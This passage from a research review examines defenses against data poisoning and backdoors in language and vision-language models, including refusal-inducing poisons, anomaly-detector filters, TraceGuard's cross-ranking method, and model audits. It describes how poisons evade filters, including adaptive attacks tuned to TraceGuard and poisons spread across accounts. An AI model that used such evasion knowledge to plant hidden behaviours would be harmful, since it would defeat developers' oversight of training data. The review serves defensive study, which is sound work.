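Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to refuse before fine-tuning began, because its developers had trained it to turn down harmful requests. It would then only have to apply a familiar response to a new topic, which is easier than learning to write new answers. The researchers also argue theoretically that an attack of this kind has to change the parameters less than one that teaches a new behaviour. The invented refusal with a loss of 0.39 shows how this could happen.

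Their test can't confirm this explanation because they scored the examples after six epochs. By that point the filter in the 2023 study had already failed on poisons unrelated to refusals, so the 48% could come from either the length of training or the model's earlier training on refusals. Scoring the same examples before fine-tuning, and again after one or two epochs, would help separate these causes. If the model had already learned refusals, their loss should be low from the beginning.

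They also considered a forgetting-based filter, which fine-tunes the poisoned model further and deletes the examples it forgets most. They rejected it without running it because some of the refusals had survived further training in an earlier test. In that test, however, 150 epochs on 1,000 unrelated questions about cricket left a refusal rate of 19% to 27% on the targeted topics, compared with an average of 90.5% for the same kind of model in the main tests. Because the model lost much of the poisoned behavior, the filter might have caught a good share of the poisons.

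### Screening crowdsourced examples

Furukawa and Oprea tested filters that examine the text itself. Their privacy attack makes the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed. The poisons contain nothing harmful or garbled and read like ordinary examples on the subject. The test set contained 5,040 benign mathematics examples and 100 poisons.

The first three filters were anomaly detectors for text. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a model on artificial tasks about tokens and whole sequences, and SIK converts each text's feature vector into a sparse code in which unusual texts should stand out. Each detector scored the prompts alone, the answers alone and both together, and flagged the highest-scoring 2% of texts. The fourth filter was a language model that judged whether each example suited the task, answered the question,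 was safe, respected privacy and followed the safeguards.

The table gives the F1 scores.

| Filter | Prompts | Answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0.000 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SIK | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02, so only CVDD did clearly better than chance. At its best, CVDD caught 38.8% of the poisons, which would leave about 60 of the 100 poisons in the data, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisons. The judge caught 4.1% of the poisons, and 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisons, slightly less than their share of the whole set.

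The 2% cut-off matched the true poison rate, which made the test easier for the detectors. Furukawa and Oprea also removed duplicate texts before scoring, which made it harder, and the results suggest that this discarded useful evidence. When DATE ran on the prompts, it caught 40% of the poisons, but only 2% of the roughly 100 prompts it flagged were poisons. That is about two poisoned prompts, so only about five different ones can have remained after duplicates were removed. If the 100 poisons really shared five prompts, counting repeated prompts might have found nearly all of them. The study does not report testing this method, which an attacker could counter by rewording the prompts and which could also flag clean data that contains repeated prompts.

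Furukawa and Oprea measured only detection. They did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so it is unknown how removing those 39% would affect the attack.

### TraceGuard: looking for agreement between rankings

The detectors in that study score each text by how unusual it is. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, consider poisons as a group. Each can look plausible, but together they must push the model towards one target behaviour, so they probably share something, such as a phrase or a link between one kind of image and another kind of text. TraceGuard filters image-text pairs, which developers use to train models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. It compares the pairs using public image and text encoders, networks that turn a picture or a text into a feature vector, and doesn't need to train a model on the suspect data.

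Suppose someone pairs a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat. The photographs most similar to it have captions about dogs, so its own caption disagrees with theirs. To measure this, let $N(i)$ be the $k = 10$ pairs whose images are closest to the image of pair $i$, and let $e(y_i)$ be the feature vector of its text, scaled to length 1. The *neighbour support* is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \langle e(y_i),\, e(y_j)\rangle$$

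A low value is suspicious. TraceGuard computes the same number in the other direction, from similar texts to their images, and adds four more features:

- *Neighbour disagreement* moves from a pair to its image neighbours and on to their text neighbours, then repeats this in the opposite order. It measures how differently the two routes end.
- *Support gap* measures how much the similarity between a pair and its neighbours drops when the comparison switches from images to texts, or from texts to images.
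- *Phrase frequency* is the share of the dataset that contains the pair's most common phrase.
- *Erasure gain* is the largest increase in neighbour support that results from deleting one phrase from the text.

An ordinary photograph with an unusual caption may stand out on one feature. To reduce such false alarms, TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10%. This count, $a_i$, runs from 0 to 5. TraceGuard then works as follows:

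1. Choose the ranking whose top pairs also rank highly in the others.
2. For several fractions $p$ of the dataset, compute the contrast $c$, which is the average count among the top $p$ of that ranking minus the average among all other pairs.
3. Among the fractions with a contrast of at least 1, take the one with the largest value of $p\,(c - 2)$.
4. Look for an uncommon phrase that many of the selected pairs share. If there is one, form a second set from all the pairs that contain it, including pairs that ranked lower. Otherwise, look for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking and form a smaller set from the pairs above it.
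5. Remove whichever qualifying set has the greatest contrast.

The third step replaces the poison rate that many older filters need as an input. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

| Fraction $p$ | Contrast $c$ | $p\,(c-2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| 20% | 1.5 | −0.100 |

The rule selects 5%. A smaller set would omit pairs that several rankings flag, and a larger one would include many that only one ranking flags.

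### What TraceGuard caught and missed

Li and colleagues tested 19 attack configurations. TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean pairs, and it removed at least 90% of the poisons in every configuration. VDC, the best of the older filters, uses a vision-language model to check whether image and text are consistent. It removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean pairs. Filtering pairs by image-text similarity removed 36.5% of the poisons, and almost none under several attacks whose captions matched the images.

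In models trained on the filtered data, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. One of these attacks had a success rate of only 0.02% before filtering. In five further comparisons, attack success was between 59% and 100% after deleting a fixed 5% of the data, but at most 3.2% when TraceGuard set the amount to delete.

A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. Against one attack on image-text training, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisons, yet attack success rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, removing every poison reduced attack success to 1.55%, so the few that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

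TraceGuard did much worse at low poison rates. In tests that varied the rate of one attack, it missed the poisons at all four rates below 5%. This is a serious limit for large datasets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* compared language models trained from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Attack success depended on how many of these the model had encountered, and 100 were too few. If a few hundred are enough, they make up far less than 5% of a corpus of a million documents.

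On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard still removed 5% to 10% of the pairs when they came from one source, and 20% when they came from several. This is partly because, in the third step, TraceGuard uses the smallest fraction it tested if none reaches the required contrast, so it has no way to classify a dataset as clean. Its results also depended on the choice of encoder, and it recovered less well when several attacks were present together.

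TraceGuard compares images with text, so a defender can't apply it directly to a chatbot's text-only examples. The prompt and answer might take the place of the image and caption, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

### Better signals, or more than filtering

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported that their poisoned data survived all eleven data-level defenses they tested.

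These failures may mean that filters need better signals. In the test by Wu, Hong and colleagues, loss perfectly separated the poisons from the clean examples, but the poisons had low loss and the filter removed high-loss examples. TraceGuard roughly doubled the detection rate of the best older filter by measuring relations between examples. The gradient filters for text, GraCeFul and GradSentry, caught all or nearly all of the poisons in most of their tests. Simple checks are also worth running against crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues found that counting unusual words and using a language-model judge each caught every example with an odd trigger word in one dataset, although the judge also flagged 6% of the clean examples.

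A better signal can lose its value once attackers know about it. Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew everything about TraceGuard and adapted their poisons to it. For one attack, the share of poisons caught fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate before any defense also fell, from 87% to 8%. For another, the share caught fell to 12.7%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Attackers therefore sometimes, but not always, have to accept a weaker attack to evade a filter.

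Draganov and colleagues favour the other reading, that a developer should combine records of where data came from, checks on the whole dataset, and tests of the trained model. Their main experiments illustrate the value of records of origin. Unless they stated otherwise, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so a filter that compares examples with one another had no clean majority to use as a reference. A developer who knew that the whole dataset came from one unfamiliar supplier could reject it without finding any suspicious examples. Records of origin would also help with crowdsourced data if one account had sent all 100 poisoned examples, but they would help less if the attacker had spread them over 100 accounts.

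Testing trained models for poisoning has had mixed results. Draganov and colleagues asked the poisoned models direct questions and had a language model judge whether something was wrong with the answers. The judge flagged every test of the ordinary attack, but also 30% of the tests of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well against a backdoor attack, and an automated auditing program barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones for either attack. Al Mamun and colleagues tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. Its accuracy was at least 98% on older attacks but between 5% and 13% on their own refusal attack.

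Ordinary performance tests can mislead a developer into keeping poisoned data, because that data may also improve the model's score. In the benchmark study by Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning on the poisoned data raised the model's benchmark score in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, while the planted behaviour appeared on 82% to 100% of inputs with the trigger.
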